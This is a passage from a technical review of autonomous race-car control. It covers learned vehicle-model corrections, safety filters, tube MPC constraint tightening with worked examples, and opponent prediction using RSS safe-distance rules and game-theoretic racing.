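Pinho (2021), in *Learning to Drive Autonomously a Race Car*, observed this effect in a simulator for student race cars. His MPC had a dynamic single-track model with nonlinear tyres, and used data from earlier laps to drive faster. Over ten laps, the lap time fell from 19.36 s to 17.43 s. The average one-step error, which combines the errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, rose from about 0.21 to 0.30. The car then went outside the track limits at a hairpin and in the first corner, where it would have hit the cones.

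Pinho added a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the model's error from earlier measurements. The corrected controller stayed on the track and was faster, with a last lap of 16.96 s. But its average remaining error grew from at most 0.07 in the first four laps to 0.13 later, so an estimate based on the early laps would have been too small by almost half. Some individual errors were larger than these averages.

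The Gaussian process correction still helped outside its training data. With a longer horizon and more aggressive settings, the uncorrected error reached 0.39, which Pinho says was higher than anything in the original training data. The correction reduced it to about 0.15, but a designer could only know this after measuring the error at the new speeds.

### How much learning can correct

Newer methods need less data. *Interactive Semi-Parametric On-Track Learning for Vehicle Dynamics in Autonomous Racing* (2026) learns from a single lap. It alternates between adjusting the vehicle model's physical parameters and learning a correction for the remaining error. This reduced the original model's error by 90.0% in sideways speed and 81.6% in turning rate. Adjusting the parameters alone could not make up for effects missing from the equations. A Gaussian process with fixed parameters did better,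 but its error in turning rate remained high. *MAP2* (2026) learns from real driving data to correct the steering commands themselves, and computes each correction in 2.0 ms.

Some error remains after any such correction. In a simulation of the Modena circuit, Wischnewski gave the car 30% less front grip than the controller expected, 20% more rear grip and a steering offset of 0.01 rad. The controller learned a two-parameter correction while driving. It also estimated the 90th percentile of the gap between requested and actual sideways acceleration, as a percentage of the current limit. This value fell from 11.5% to 9%, mostly in the first ten laps. The smaller error let the controller drive closer to the limits, and the lap time fell from 77.8 s to 76.5 s.

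One sample in ten still exceeds the 90th-percentile error, so that value can't serve as a bound on the error at every step. Wischnewski attributes part of the error that remains after the correction to steering and turning dynamics that the model leaves out. Methods that tighten a planner's constraints need a bound on this remaining error, which the designer has to measure after adding the correction.

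### A safety filter for a drifting car

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to drift a simulated car, keeping its rear tyres sliding at the limit of grip. Every 0.1 s, the policy chooses the curvature the car should follow and the road friction the controller should assume. A predictive safety filter can change the curvature but not the friction. The filter's constraints require the car to stay within 1.5 m of the reference path, and a training episode ends if the car is more than 5 m from it.

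In an early training episode shown in the paper, the filter heavily changed the policy's proposed actions, but the car still strayed far enough to end the episode. It was then more than three times as far from the path as the filter's constraint allows, although the abstract says that the filter ensures safe learning.

The filter's model is one possible explanation. It predicts only the distance from the path and the heading error, over ten steps, and holds speed, side slip and turning rate constant, so it leaves out how the car responds to the filter's corrections. Zhou and colleagues assume that these three quantities change little around a steady drift, but an untrained policy can easily change them a lot. The filter also has no terminal set, and the policy's friction values reach the controller without passing through the filter. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so model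 error may be only part of the problem.

In a comparison without the filter, letting the policy adjust the friction value reduced the controller's error in drifting speed from 0.52 to 0.46 m/s, or 11.5%. An MPC planner had an error of 0.54 m/s. The errors in side slip and turning rate barely changed. The reward depends on how closely the car follows the path, so the policy may also have learned a friction value that improves tracking but differs from the real one.

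The filter reduced the trained policy's average distance from the path by 26%. Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained system on three new tracks with similar curvature. It followed all of them more closely than the MPC planner did, but its root-mean-square distance from the path rose from 0.13 m on the training track to between 0.26 and 0.39 m. Measuring the error only on the training track would have underestimated the error on the new tracks by a factor of two to three.

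## Tightening the constraints to allow for vehicle model error

Once a designer has measured how far the car strays from its model, the planner can allow for that error. Robust MPC does this through constraint tightening, planning with stricter limits than the real ones so that a car that strays from its plan still meets the real limits. This extends the guarantee from the model to every car that differs from it by no more than a stated amount.

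### Building the margin

A robust planner needs five ingredients.

1. A description of the real car as the model plus an error, $x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k)+w_k$, where $w_k$ always lies in a known bounded set $\mathcal{W}$.
2. A feedback law. The planner computes planned states $z_i$ and planned controls $v_i$, but the car applies $u_i=v_i+K(x_i-z_i)$. The matrix $K$ turns the deviation from the plan into a correction.
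3. A region $\mathcal{E}_i$ that contains every deviation $x_i-z_i$ that can arise after $i$ steps. It starts as a single point, $\mathcal{E}_0=\{0\}$. If the model is linear, $F(x,u)=Ax+Bu$, the region grows according to $\mathcal{E}_{i+1}=(A+BK)\,\mathcal{E}_i\oplus\mathcal{W}$, where $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum.
4. Tightened constraints. The planned state $z_i$ must stay in $\mathcal{X}$ when any deviation in $\mathcal{E}_i$ is added to it, and the planned control $v_i$ must stay in $\mathcal{U}$ when any correction in $K\mathcal{E}_i$ is added.
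5. A terminal set that a terminal controller never leaves, whatever error in $\mathcal{W}$ occurs. The whole region $z_N\oplus\mathcal{E}_N$ must lie inside it.

The regions around the planned states form a tube, so engineers call this method tube MPC. In HILEPP the tracking controller would supply the feedback law.

The equation for $\mathcal{E}_{i+1}$ is exact only for a linear model. Wischnewski linearises the car's motion around a trajectory and counts the resulting error as part of $w$. He describes each region by an ellipsoid with a matrix $M$, which makes the tightening easy to compute. A limit $h^\top x\le g$ becomes

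$$h^\top z+\sqrt{h^\top M h}\le g.$$

The planner can compute the square root before the optimisation starts, so the solver has hardly any more work than without the tube.

The margin on the controls is easy to forget. If the feedback law may need 3 kN of HILEPP's 20 kN braking force to correct errors, plans can use only 17 kN, and the planned stopping distance from 60 m/s grows from 104 m to 123 m.

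### A worked example with lateral error

Let $e$ be the car's sideways deviation from its plan, in metres, and suppose the feedback law removes a fifth of it at each step:

$$e_{\text{next}}=0.8\,e+w,\qquad |w|\le0.1.$$

After $i$ steps the deviation is at most

$$0.1\,(1+0.8+\dots+0.8^{\,i-1})=0.5\,(1-0.8^{\,i}),$$

which never exceeds 0.5 m. Without feedback the factor is 1 instead of 0.8, and the errors simply add up. The table shows what this means for a track that extends 7 m to either side of the centre line.

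| Steps ahead | Largest deviation with feedback | Limit for the plan | Largest deviation without feedback | Limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 6.90 m | 0.10 m | 6.90 m |
| 2 | 0.18 m | 6.82 m | 0.20 m | 6.80 m |
| 5 | 0.34 m | 6.66 m | 0.50 m | 6.50 m |
| 10 | 0.45 m | 6.55 m | 1.00 m | 6.00 m |
| 50 | 0.50 m | 6.50 m | 5.00 m | 2.00 m |

HILEPP plans 50 steps ahead. With feedback in the prediction, its plans could go up to 6.5 m from the centre line, out of the 7 m available. Without feedback, they would have to end within 2 m of the centre line, to allow for a 5 m error. The real car would probably never be that far off its plan, because HILEPP replans from a new measurement every 0.1 s, but the tightened constraints account for this only if the prediction includes a feedback law.

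Some designs use a single region over the whole horizon, large enough for any number of steps. In the example, the limit would be 6.5 m from the first step onwards. Wischnewski points out that such a region is hard to compute for nonlinear systems and can tighten the constraints more than necessary. He instead uses regions that grow along the horizon.

The cap on sideways acceleration also needs a margin, so that the tyres have enough grip left for the feedback law's corrections. At a deviation of 0.5 m, the feedback law has to move the car 0.1 m sideways in one step of 0.1 s, which at 20 m/s takes a heading change of about 0.05 rad. If the tyres are already at their limit, the car can't make this correction and the factor of 0.8 is wrong.

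### Why a plan still exists at the next step

Without model error, the proof of recursive feasibility reuses the old plan, which works because the car is exactly at its planned position. With model error, the car may be up to 0.1 m away after one step. The planner can still reuse the old plan if it starts from the car's real position and uses the feedback law to return toward the old plan. After $i$ more steps, the adjusted plan differs from the old one by at most $0.1\times0.8^{\,i}$ m.

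The new plan also has more room. The old plan reached that moment after $i+1$ steps and had to keep a margin of $0.5(1-0.8^{\,i+1})$, while the new plan reaches it after $i$ steps and needs only $0.5(1-0.8^{\,i})$. The difference is

$$0.5\,(0.8^{\,i}-0.8^{\,i+1})=0.1\times0.8^{\,i},$$

exactly the largest shift. The shifted plan therefore meets the tightened constraints, and the robust terminal set supplies its last step.

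### What the guarantee covers now

The guarantee is now that the real car meets the original constraints at every step if the tightened problem is feasible at the start, the measured state is correct, and $w_k$ lies in $\mathcal{W}$ at every step. This replaces the premises about the model and tracking with a single premise about the size of the error. A designer can test that premise on recorded drives, which was not possible for the claim that a model is exact.

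A learned policy can take the car to speeds and accelerations outside the range of the recorded drives, so $\mathcal{W}$ must also cover the model errors there.

The guarantee doesn't hold when the model error $w$ exceeds its assumed bound. If $w$ is as large as 0.2 m, the deviation in the example can reach 1 m, so a car that plans to drive along the 6.5 m limit could end up 0.5 m off the track. A steering offset or a steady crosswind can cause this because it pushes the car the same way at every step. With a constant error of 0.2 m, the deviation passes 0.5 m after four steps, or 0.4 s.

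The bound can also be far too cautious for errors that change direction. If $w$ takes any value between −0.1 and 0.1 m with equal probability, independently at each step, the deviation's standard deviation is just under 0.1 m, and the 0.5 m margin is more than five times that. Constraint tightening still has to cover a steady push in one direction because the set $\mathcal{W}$ doesn't exclude it.

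Robust predictive filters assume a disturbance of known magnitude, and stochastic filters assume one with a known probability distribution, so Wabersich and Zeilinger note that a disturbance larger than assumed can leave a filter without a valid plan. Their recovery mechanism lets the solver violate the state constraints for a penalty, but makes these constraints stricter further along the horizon. This tightening makes the total violation shrink from one step to the next, so the system returns to states with a valid plan. This assumes that the system follows its model again after the disturbance.

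### Tubes on race cars

Wischnewski put tube MPC on a full-size car. His controller tracks the sideways deviation, its rate of change and the speed error, and treats everything the model leaves out as unknown accelerations acting on the car. In tests with a detailed vehicle simulator and real control hardware, it satisfied the constraints much better than MPC without a tube at the same lap time. In these tests, the choice of feedback law made little difference, but adjusting the assumed size of the model error was a useful way to trade speed against robustness.

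In a separate simulation study, the tube controller with its simple point-mass model also outperformed MPC with a nonlinear tyre model and no tube. Wischnewski attributes this to errors in the tyre model, which the second controller did not allow for. A simple model with an allowance for error can therefore be more useful than a detailed model without one.

Wischnewski's team used this controller in the two-car race at Las Vegas, which is good evidence that the method runs fast enough and tolerates frequent changes of plan. The race is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the car could have coped with the errors that occurred even if the assumed error bound was wrong.

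More recent work lets the tube depend on how the car is driving. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, describe the whole tube by one number, the tube size $\sigma$. Leaving out some smaller terms, it follows

$$\dot\sigma=-\lambda\sigma+f_\sigma(x,u),$$

and every constraint $h_j(x,u)\le0$ becomes $h_j(x,u)+c_j\sigma\le0$. The constant $\lambda$ describes how quickly feedback brings neighbouring trajectories together, and $f_\sigma$ is the uncertainty in the current driving state. In steady driving the tube size settles at $f_\sigma/\lambda$, just as the margin in the example settles at $0.1/0.2$.

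The uncertainty grows with speed, throttle, braking and the demand for sideways grip, so the planner keeps a small margin on a straight and a larger one in a hairpin. The first step of each plan has no margin, so the next control can use the car's full performance.

Bongard and colleagues assume that the peak sideways tyre force is within 2.5% of the model's value and that unknown forces on the car are at most 150 N. They chose this narrow range to avoid excessive caution. They then tested the controller in simulation on the Yas Marina circuit with errors outside the range. Three tyre parameters were 5% too low, a fourth was 5% too high, and constant forces of 200 N acted along and across the car. The planner with the tube violated no constraints. Without the tube, the same planner often failed to find a valid plan and exceeded the limits on track position and acceleration.

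In a harsher test, Bongard and colleagues halved the maximum force at the rear axle along part of the first corner. The car without the tube spun and did not recover, while the car with the tube, which was driving more slowly, regained control. They conclude that the controller can handle more uncertainty than they designed it for. But they did not test a planner without a tube at the lower speed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the changing margin rather than the lower speed.

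The tube is also not a proven bound for the simulated car. To compute $\lambda$, Bongard and colleagues simplified the vehicle model and replaced the tyre curves with straight lines. This gave a small value, so they re-estimated $\lambda$ from simulated trajectories. The limits on track position and acceleration are also soft. The method is still fast. The tube raised the median solving time from 1.9 to 2.2 ms, and the slowest 1% of solutions became slightly faster because the solver had less trouble near the limits.

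A more accurate model should allow a smaller margin. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (Bongard, Jank and colleagues, 2026) combines the same kind of tube with a model that includes changes in slope and banking. At the first Lesmo corner at Monza, the road slopes down and then levels out, which presses the car onto the road and gives the tyres more grip. Models that ignore this underestimate the load on both axles.

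In 20 simulated scenarios at up to 255 km/h, the new model gave smaller maximum deviations from the path than two simpler models and kept the car stable at higher acceleration limits. Because Bongard and colleagues kept the tightening scheme designed for flat roads, the test does not show how far the margin could shrink. They describe recursive feasibility as a design aim, not a proven property.

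### Replacing the worst case with statistics

A worst-case bound has to cover the largest model error, even if that error occurs only in one corner. Statistical methods instead estimate how the error varies with the driving state, or how often it reaches a given size. All of these methods need an assumption about states missing from the data.

| Method | What it bounds | With what probability | Assumption about unseen states |
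|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | The error at every step | Always | The error is no larger there |
| Gaussian process | The error in one state, for one control | A chosen level, such as 95% | The chosen similarity measure and noise level are right |
| Quantile estimate | The error at one step | A chosen level, such as 90% | Errors have the same distribution as in the data |
| Ensemble of neural networks | The states reachable within the horizon | Always, if the noise has a known limit | Networks that agree are also right |
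| Probabilistic safety filter | Constraint violations over time | A chosen level | The assumed error distribution or error bound still holds |

The probability in the third column can apply to a single step or to a whole race. If a bound holds with 99% probability at each step and the planner takes ten steps a second, the error will exceed the bound six times a minute on average. To keep the chance of any such error in a minute to at most 1%, a limit of 1 in 60,000 per step is enough. A single large error may not cause a crash, but it violates the assumption behind the worst-case proof. Stochastic MPC therefore uses chance constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability, and any claim based on them should specify the period that probability covers.

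A Gaussian process relies on a function $k$, the kernel, to measure how similar a new state is to the recorded ones. The variance of the estimate at a new point $x_*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k(x_*,X)\,\big(k(X,X)+\sigma_M^2 I\big)^{-1}k(X,x_*),$$

where $X$ holds the recorded points and $\sigma_M$ is the assumed measurement noise. If the error really follows this model, it stays within about two standard deviations of the estimate 95% of the time.

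This formula doesn't include the recorded errors themselves. If a car drives the same laps on a dry track and a wet one, the Gaussian process gives the same variance for both under the same kernel and noise setting, even if the model's errors are ten times larger in the wet. Wischnewski therefore describes this variance as closer to a measure of how well the data cover the states than to the true uncertainty of the model. Designers can fit the kernel and noise level to the data, but they usually do this in advance because it takes too much computation while driving. The matrix inversion also takes more computation as the number of data points grows.

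The learning method behind Wischnewski's Modena simulation estimates a quantile of the remaining error without assuming that the error is normally distributed. Both this method and Gaussian processes gave reliable uncertainty estimates when the errors were normally distributed, but only the quantile method did so when they were not, as is usually the case on a real car. The quantile is estimated from past errors, so it gives little information about errors on the first lap after rain starts.

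An optimiser makes the problem of unseen states worse because it searches for plans that score well, and some plans score well only because the model is wrong. Bongard and colleagues ran into this with their Monza controller. When the rear tyres were already sliding, the model predicted that more throttle would shift weight onto the rear axle and so increase its grip. On a real car the suspension reacts too slowly for that, and the wheels would spin. They had to leave the throttle out of part of the load calculation whenever the car's side slip exceeded 0.06 rad. Random test drives might never have revealed this error, since it matters most in the plans the solver tends to choose.

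### A safety filter that avoids uncertain predictions

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this problem with a constraint. Their filter, UPSi, uses an ensemble of five neural networks as its learned model. Each predicts the next state and the size of the random noise around it. If the networks disagree about the next state, they probably lack training data for that situation.

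For a single state variable, let $\sigma_n^2$ be the estimated variance of the noise and $\sigma_d^2$ the variance between the networks' predictions. The filter accepts a plan only if

$$\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_d^2}\ge\xi$$

at every step. With a threshold $\xi$ of 0.9, the disagreement can be at most a third as large as the noise, measured in standard deviations. The solver can no longer choose a plan just because the networks know too little about it to predict its dangers. As training adds data, more states pass the test and the policy can explore further.

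Within the accepted states, UPSi surrounds the plan with ellipsoids, much like Wischnewski's tube, and adds a term for the error of the linear approximation. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach. The proof requires known limits on the noise and on how quickly the system's behaviour changes from state to state. It also assumes that the networks never underestimate the noise and that their average prediction has no systematic error. The last of these assumptions is the hardest to check, because five networks trained on the same data can agree and still all be wrong. Proving that a valid plan always exists requires several more assumptions, including an initial controller that is already safe.

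To check the tube, they simulated a cart balancing a pole 100,000 times from one starting state, with the required limits known and a model trained on plenty of data. Every trajectory stayed inside the ellipsoids. This supports the calculation, but the assumptions were easy to meet with a single starting state and a well-trained model.

For RL, they then used a simpler filter that had no feedback law, left out the linearisation term and treated the constraints as soft, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. Its ellipsoids covered a chosen share of the predicted distribution (70% for a pendulum, 95% for the cart and 40% for a drone) rather than all possible noise. If the solver failed, the filter followed the previous plan, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's does. When that plan ran out, it passed the policy's action through unchecked.

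Over eight training runs per task, UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but doesn't restrict plans to states where the networks agree. The difference was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. Frauenknecht and colleagues show the violations only as curves, but they give the share of training steps at which the solver found no valid plan. For the cart, it was 0.75% with UPSi and 7.15% with XMPSC, and for the drone it was 0.42% with UPSi and 0.65% with XMPSC. The trained policies earned about as much reward as those trained without a filter.

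All of these tests were in simulation, and UPSi is too slow for a race car. One optimisation took 0.04 to 0.1 s for the pendulum, which has two state variables, but 10 to 26 s for the drone, which has twelve. HILEPP has five state variables and replans every 0.1 s.

### Paying for the margin with speed

A car's maximum speed through a bend grows with the square root of the sideways acceleration it may use. If the planner keeps 1 m/s² of HILEPP's 8 m/s² limit in reserve, the maximum speed in a bend of 50 m radius drops from 20 to 18.7 m/s.

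A team can also look for the right margin by testing on the track. In another experiment, Wischnewski used Gaussian processes to predict three safety measures for the next lap: wheel slip, the difference in side slip between the axles, and the car's largest deviation from its path. The algorithm then raised the assumed tyre grip as long as the predictions stayed within set limits. This worked on a full-size car, but the measures describe a whole lap, so they can show that the controller works acceptably without bounding the model error at each step.

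If the bound is too large, the tightened problem has no solution. In the lateral example, the margin takes up the entire 7 m when $w$ reaches 1.4 m per step. Without feedback, a $w$ of 0.14 m per step is enough to take up the 7 m by the end of a 50-step horizon.

Overtaking becomes impossible much sooner. Suppose an opponent drives along the centre line and the covering shapes require 3.56 m between the two cars' centres. The ego vehicle can then plan to pass between 3.56 m and 7 m from the centre line, a corridor 3.44 m wide. The planner has to tighten both sides, so a margin of 1.72 m, which corresponds to $w=0.34$ m per step, closes the corridor. Allowing for errors in the opponent's predicted position would close it at an even smaller $w$.

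If the measured bound closes such gaps, the designer can improve the model, make the feedback faster, or limit the car to speeds at which the error is smaller. The designer could also assume a smaller $\mathcal{W}$ than the data support, and the solver would then find plans again. The proof would still be valid, but there would no longer be good reason to believe its assumption that the model error stays within $\mathcal{W}$. The 2.5% range for tyre force in Bongard and colleagues' planner, for example, is much narrower than the 30% loss of front grip that Wischnewski simulated at Modena.

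## Choosing what to assume about opponents

Constraint tightening can work with small margins because feedback keeps pulling the ego vehicle back to its plan. The controller has no such feedback for an opponent, so the error in the opponent's predicted position can grow over the whole horizon. The designer therefore has to assume a limit on this error.

Let $\mathcal{O}_i$ be the prediction set, the region in which the planner assumes the opponent will be $i$ steps ahead, and let $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ be the area the ego vehicle covers in state $x_i$. The planner requires

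$$\mathcal{B}(x_i)\cap\mathcal{O}_i=\varnothing,\qquad i=0,\dots,N.$$

A larger prediction set gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room to drive. The table compares four ways to choose it.

| The planner allows for | Guarantee if the assumption holds | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted trajectory | No collision if the opponent drives exactly as predicted | Very little | The opponent brakes, steers or accelerates differently |
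| Every motion the opponent can physically make | No collision, whatever the opponent does | Hardly any overtaking, and often no valid plan | The opponent has more grip or power than assumed |
| Every motion that a rule of conduct permits | No collision that the ego vehicle causes | Longer following distances | The opponent breaks the rule, or the rule contains a wrong number |
| The opponent's best move in a game with known aims | No collision if all cars solve the same game and pick the same solution | Long computing times | The opponent has other aims |

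### One predicted trajectory

HILEPP predicts a single future for each opponent, in which the opponent keeps its current heading relative to the track and its driving or braking force stays constant. The planner assumes zero force for a car ahead of the ego vehicle, so that car holds its speed. It assumes full braking for a car level with the ego vehicle or behind it.

Reiter and colleagues based their assumptions about opponents on the rules of Roborace and F1TENTH, two competitions for autonomous race cars. In a duel, the car behind is mainly responsible for avoiding a crash, and the car in front must not provoke one. When the ego vehicle leads, the full-braking prediction is meant to leave the follower at least the safe option of stopping. Reiter and colleagues know of no rigorous rule for what duelling cars may do, and they call their version a heuristic.

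The two predictions settle who would be responsible for a crash, but they don't exclude one. Suppose the ego vehicle follows one of the stronger opponents at 50 m/s, with no room to pass. The opponent weighs 600 kg and has 20 kN of braking force, so it can brake at 33.3 m/s² and stop in 37.5 m. The ego vehicle brakes at 17.2 m/s² and needs 72.5 m. If it reacts after 0.1 s, it travels another 5 m first, so the gap between the bumpers must be at least

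$$5+72.5-37.5=40\text{ m}.$$

Under the constant-speed prediction, the gap never changes, so the planner accepts any gap at which the covering shapes don't overlap. With a correct cover, the smallest such gap is about 1 m. If the leader brakes fully at that gap and the ego vehicle brakes fully 0.1 s later, they collide with a speed difference of about 6 m/s. With a 20 m gap, the speed difference has longer to build up and reaches about 26 m/s at impact.

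Even a 40 m gap is not enough with this prediction. The leader is slower at each new plan, but the planner again predicts that it will hold its new speed. A planner that brakes only when its current prediction requires braking would wait about 0.9 s and then hit the leader at about 37 m/s. HILEPP's cost function favours such late braking.

The prediction also fails in ordinary racing. With a lateral acceleration limit of 13 m/s², a stronger opponent can take a bend of 50 m radius at about 25 m/s, so it has to brake hard at the end of a fast straight, but HILEPP predicts that it will take the bend at its current speed. The printed equations for the opponent also omit the track edges. If a car on the centre line is moving at 60 m/s and pointing 0.1 rad to one side, its predicted position leaves the track after about 1.2 s. From then on, the planner treats the track as free, although the real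 car will almost certainly have steered back.

The opposite prediction, that cars behind will brake fully and immediately, allows the ego vehicle to cut in very late. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 40 m/s when it moves in front of a 600 kg car travelling at 60 m/s. Under this prediction, the follower needs 6 m to shed the extra 20 m/s, so the planner accepts a gap only slightly larger than that. A reaction time of 0.1 s raises the distance to 8 m. If the follower's tyres also allow only 9.8 m/s², it needs 22 m.

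In the HILEPP experiments, all opponents ran the same planner and so followed the same convention. No safety violations were reported, which is some evidence that the convention works among cars that share it, but a human driver or another team's software might not follow it.

### Every motion the opponent can physically make

A planner can allow for every motion the opponent's engine, brakes and tyres permit, rather than guess which one the opponent will choose. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state that some sequence of controls could lead to from the opponent's measured state. The table gives a simple outer estimate of this set for a stronger opponent at 50 m/s, based on its limits on sideways acceleration, braking, driving force and top speed.

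| Time ahead | Reach to either side | Length of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.6 m | 6.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 6.5 m | 24 m |
| 1.5 s | 14.6 m | 50 m |

These figures are for the centre of the car and don't include the size of its body. The track edges are only 7 m from the centre line, so an opponent in the middle blocks the whole width after about a second. The ego vehicle can then follow at a distance but can hardly ever plan to overtake.

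Cars behind the ego vehicle are a worse problem. If the ego vehicle brakes fully for a bend and a car 20 m behind keeps its speed, the car behind hits it after about 1.5 s. Under the worst-case assumption, the ego vehicle has no valid plan, because it can't brake safely and can't take the bend without braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes the same point with a car surrounded by traffic. No action by that car can rule out a crash, and forbidding it from ever being in such a position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

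Planning how to react to the opponent can recover some of the lost room. An ordinary plan is a single trajectory that has to avoid every possible motion of the opponent. Nair, Tseng and Borrelli (2022), in *Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control*, instead optimise over feedback policies, so that later controls can depend on what the obstacle has done. For example, the ego vehicle can plan to pass on the right if the opponent moves left and to stay behind otherwise. They tested the method on simulated traffic intersections, with versions for predictions that give a bounded region and for probabilistic predictions. Feedback doesn't help when a vehicle behind could hit the ego vehicle however it reacts.

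### Every motion that a rule of conduct permits

Assuming that opponents follow a rule of conduct excludes the motions that would make driving impossible if a car had to guard against them. In tort law, the duty of care requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned one interpretation of this duty into a mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its five rules include not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. The model aims to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, but other drivers can still crash into it.

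For two cars in one lane, the rule against hitting a car from behind requires a minimum gap between them. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars.

1. The rear car responds after a time $\rho$. Until then it may accelerate at up to $a$, so it covers at most $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of at most $v_r+a\rho$.
2. It then brakes at $b_r$ or more and stops within another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_r)$.
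3. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$, so it travels at least $v_f^2/(2b_f)$ before it stops.
4. The model assumes that $b_f$ is larger than $b_r$. If the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stand still. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Comparing the stopping positions gives the safe distance

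$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $a=0$, the formula reproduces the 40 m of the braking-leader example. The next table uses HILEPP's full driving force during the response time, which is an acceleration of 8.6 m/s². Both cars are moving at 50 m/s.

| Response time | Braking of the ego vehicle | Hardest braking of the leader | Gap needed |
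|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 17.2 m/s² | 33.3 m/s² | 43 m |
| 0.1 s | 17.2 m/s² | 25 m/s² | 30 m |
| 0.5 s | 17.2 m/s² | 33.3 m/s² | 74 m |
| 0.1 s | 9.8 m/s² | 33.3 m/s² | 100 m |
| 0.1 s | 9.8 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 0.1 s | 17.2 m/s² | unlimited | 80 m |

The required gap depends most on the difference in braking between the two cars. Two cars that brake equally well can follow each other closely even on poor tyres, but an error in the ego vehicle's braking model can more than double the gap.

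The formula can be unreliable when the leader has weaker brakes than the ego vehicle. For HILEPP's 2,000 kg opponents, which brake at 10 m/s², it returns zero. The proof does not cover this case, and the gap shrinks by about a third of a metre before the ego vehicle becomes the slower car.

A safe gap protects the rear car only if that car also responds properly. RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$. The rear car must then brake at $b_r$ or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following these rules never hits the front car. Every dangerous period begins with a gap of $d_{\min}$, which is just enough for the required response, so no collision happens before the period ends, and the next dangerous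 period starts under the same conditions. An MPC planner can build in the response by predicting that the front car will brake at $b_f from now on and requiring every plan to end at a standstill behind it.

The rules also simplify driving among several cars, because the ego vehicle can work out the proper response to each car separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the lengthwise part of RSS with a proof-checking program and generates Python code that the proof also covers. This is strong evidence that the mathematics is right, but not that real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

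If the leader brakes harder than $b_f$, the proof no longer applies. For example, if the designer assumes 25 m/s² and keeps the 30 m gap, but the leader brakes at 33.3 m/s², the ego vehicle can hit it at about 21 m/s. Assuming a higher $b_f$ makes such errors rarer but the driving more timid. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. A race organiser could do the same by publishing a maximum braking rate, or by requiring every car to broadcast when it brakes.

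Rules for sideways moves are harder to carry over because RSS describes roads by their lanes, and a race track has none. The organiser would have to specify when an attacking car is entitled to room and how much the defender must leave. Papuc (2025), in *Interaction-aware autonomous drone racing*, wrote such rules for drone races. They define an attacker and a defender, the conditions for overtaking and who is responsible for a collision, and a referee program applies them.

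A rule can also define a prediction set. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) reports that Althoff and colleagues compute the areas other road users can reach, excluding behaviour for which the other driver alone would be responsible. The paper describes the resulting guarantee as covering the next one or two seconds, so a guarantee for a whole race needs a further argument about what happens each time the car replans.

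### An opponent that plays a game with known aims

A planner can use a game-theoretic model to predict what opponents will choose, whereas a rule of conduct only limits what they may do. The planner assumes that each car pursues a known aim and takes the other cars' choices into account. Unlike a fixed prediction, this approach can represent a duel in which the leader moves over because the follower is about to attack.

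Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, let two cars choose from a finite number of trajectories. In their illustration, each car has a top path, a middle path, and a bottom path that leaves the track and scores −10. The other scores are −1 for a collision or the progress made, in metres on a miniature track. Each cell of the table lists the leader's score first.

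| | Follower takes the top path | Follower takes the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes the top path | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Leader takes the middle path | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither car can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria. In one, the leader takes the middle path and the follower takes the top one, and in the other they swap paths. Both are free of collisions, but each car does better in the one where it gets the middle path. If each car assumes the other will give way, both take the middle path and crash, even though each has correctly computed an equilibrium.

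Liniger and Lygeros remove this ambiguity in another version of the game, in which only the follower loses points for a collision. The leader then always takes the middle path and the follower gives way. HILEPP's predictions in effect assume the same rule, so safety again depends on both cars obeying it.

They also assume that no car gains from causing a collision. They prefer this to a game against a worst-case opponent, which could make the ego vehicle drive too defensively. The assumption is reasonable when a crash ends the race for both cars, but learned opponents can violate it. For example, HILEPP's training reward doesn't penalise collisions.

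An opponent's aims are difficult to know in practice. In *From Cooperation to Competition*, Zhu (2024) simulated two racing cars that each solved a game over the same stretch of track. Each car's objective was to get further ahead, subject to a constraint against collisions. In one test, each car weighted its own progress five times as heavily as its rival's, but assumed that the rival weighted both equally. Each car planned to finish ahead while avoiding its rival's predicted path, but the cars collided when Zhu combined the two plans. In another test, where the two games differed less, both cars predicted the same winner and did not collide when the plans were combined.

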